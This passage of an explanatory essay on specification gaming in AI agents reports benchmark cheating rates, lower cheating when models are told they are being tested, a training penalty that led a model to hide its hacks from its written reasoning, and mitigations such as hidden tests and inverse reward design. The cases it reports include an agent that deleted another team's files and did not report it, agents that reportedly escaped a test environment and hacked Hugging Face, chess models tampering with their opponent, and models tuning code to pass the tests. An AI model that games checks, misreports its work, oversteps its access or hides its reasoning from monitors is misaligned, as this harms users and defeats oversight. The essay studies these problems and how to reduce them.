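The safety company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the company tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats. The scenarios covered tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and overstepping a boundary. In one, a model had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and finished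 without reporting the deletion.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA also describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

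These rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two had tied in Gray Swan's test. Some of Fable's cheating was easy to miss. The numbers in its reports differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. On a separate programming task, Fable moved work outside the timed function and tuned its program to the particular examples in the test.

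A single sentence in the prompt can also change the cheating rate. In one environment that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence about how a model behaves when it isn't obviously being tested.

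### A penalty that taught silence

Developers can add a penalty for cheating, but the penalty becomes part of the written objective and can also have flaws. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

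Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some number of tasks at the start, 11 of them silently. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the real number, it would have taken 126 in the same number of tasks at the end, 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored the model by looking for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

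In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty stopped such talk in the other run, though it comes from two small runs.

### Are complex objectives riskier?

A win at Go is hard to game because winning is nearly the same as the intended goal. The main exception was an adversary that beat KataGo by leaving stray stones in KataGo's territory. Its win depended on a scoring rule that human players don't use.

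It also helps that a Go program can only place stones or pass, because even a simple objective is unsafe if the agent can tamper with the system that records the result. In 2025 Palisade Research asked language models to win at chess against a stronger program, and some tried to delete or modify their opponent. The rules of chess are as clear as those of Go, but these models could access the computer that ran the game.

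A pass/fail check on code looks just as simple, but it stands in for a much larger goal. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list, but the check uses only three lists. A program that has memorised the three answers passes. GenProg, an older program that repaired software by imitating evolution, once had to remove the sorting errors from a list, and it cut the list short. Another time it passed a test by deleting the file that held the correct output.

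Adding terms to an objective can close such gaps. More test lists would catch the memorised answers, and a rule against touching the test files would have stopped GenProg's second trick. But the points for targets in the boat race and the penalty on Gemini's reasoning were also added terms, and they created the problem. The risk therefore depends less on the objective's complexity than on how far the written score can rise without the agent achieving the intended goal, and on what the agent can do.

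In theory, almost every written objective can be gamed to some extent. As Aouad and colleagues explain, Joar Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that a written reward is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies the same way as the intended reward, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward. Suppose a passenger values safety and speed equally, but the engineers count speed 1.1 times as much. A car that gives up 1.05 points of safety for 1 point of speed raises the written score by 0.05 but lowers the passenger's score by 0.05.

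This standard is strict because it treats a loss of 0.05 the same as a disaster. Scoring Go with +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 meets it, but hardly any objective for driving or conversation will.

### Measures the agent doesn't train on

Outside measures such as Gao's gold model, which judges need for learned objectives, also help detect specification gaming. A developer can use hidden tests for this. If a program passes all the visible tests but only 5% of the hidden ones, its author probably wrote it just to pass the visible tests. A program that passes 90% of both sets has a lower visible score but is far more useful.

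The outside measure has to check what the training signal misses. If the visible and hidden tests both leave out empty lists, neither will reveal a program that crashes on them. A model's written reasoning can also help catch shortcuts, as long as nobody rewards or penalises it. Google gives the accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Stopping early

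A designer can also limit how hard the agent optimises. In the table of gold scores, the best choice is to stop at about 147 answers. In practice, finding the peak requires at least some measurements of the true goal.

A common method is to subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, so that the agent stays close to its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked no better than stopping early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025), however, reports that a method of staying close to a reference behaviour beat existing methods in realistic problems.

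Limiting divergence can also make reward hacking harder to see. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to hack their rewards across a range of settings. With a KL penalty, the model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning misleadingly described an attempt to solve the problem. However, harmful behaviour outside the training tasks was less common with the penalty.

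Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if the curve for reinforcement learning starts over after each refit, splitting a run into *k* equal stages raises the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. With β = 0.2 and *d* = 5, four stages would add about 1.4. They didn't test this, and the formula can't hold for very large *k*.

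### Treating the written objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Inverse Reward Design* has the agent itself allow for mistakes in the objective. The agent assumes that the designer chose a written reward that works well in the *training* environment, and asks which true rewards would make that choice likely:

*P*(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × *U*)

*U* is the true reward the agent would earn in the training environment if it followed the written reward. β describes how reliably the designer picks a good reward and is unrelated to Gao's β.

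Suppose a robot earns 20 points for reaching a goal and loses one per step. The short route takes 6 steps and the long one 10, so they are worth 14 and 10 points. In a new place, the short route crosses lava. The written reward gives lava 0 points because the designer never thought about it. For simplicity, suppose that the designer could only have written 0 or −100 for lava, that one of these is the true value, and that the robot initially assigns them equal probability.

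If the training area had no lava, both written rewards would have produced the same behaviour there. The designer was equally likely to write either, so the 0 is no evidence that lava is harmless. The robot still gives each possibility a 50% chance, so crossing is worth 14 − 0.5 × 100 = −36 on average. It therefore takes the long route, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally would cross the lava.

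If the training area did have lava on the short route, the 0 would be strong evidence about whether lava is dangerous. With β = 1, a designer who knew that lava was harmless would write 0 about 98% of the time, since the robot would then earn 14 instead of 10. A designer who knew that it was dangerous would almost never write 0, because the robot would earn −86. The robot can therefore conclude that the lava is harmless and cross it.

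Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this on small grid maps where lava appeared only after training. Robots that planned cautiously under this uncertainty entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also takes the long way around harmless puddles, and the caution only helps if the robot can tell that the lava is new.

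Inverse reward design wouldn't have helped with the boat race. The lagoon was part of the game OpenAI trained the agent on, so an agent that assumed the score reflected its designers' wishes there would have concluded that they wanted it to go in circles. The same applies to a coding model that finds a flaw in the tests during training. The method protects against situations the designer didn't foresee, but only if the objective was right for the situations the agent trained on.
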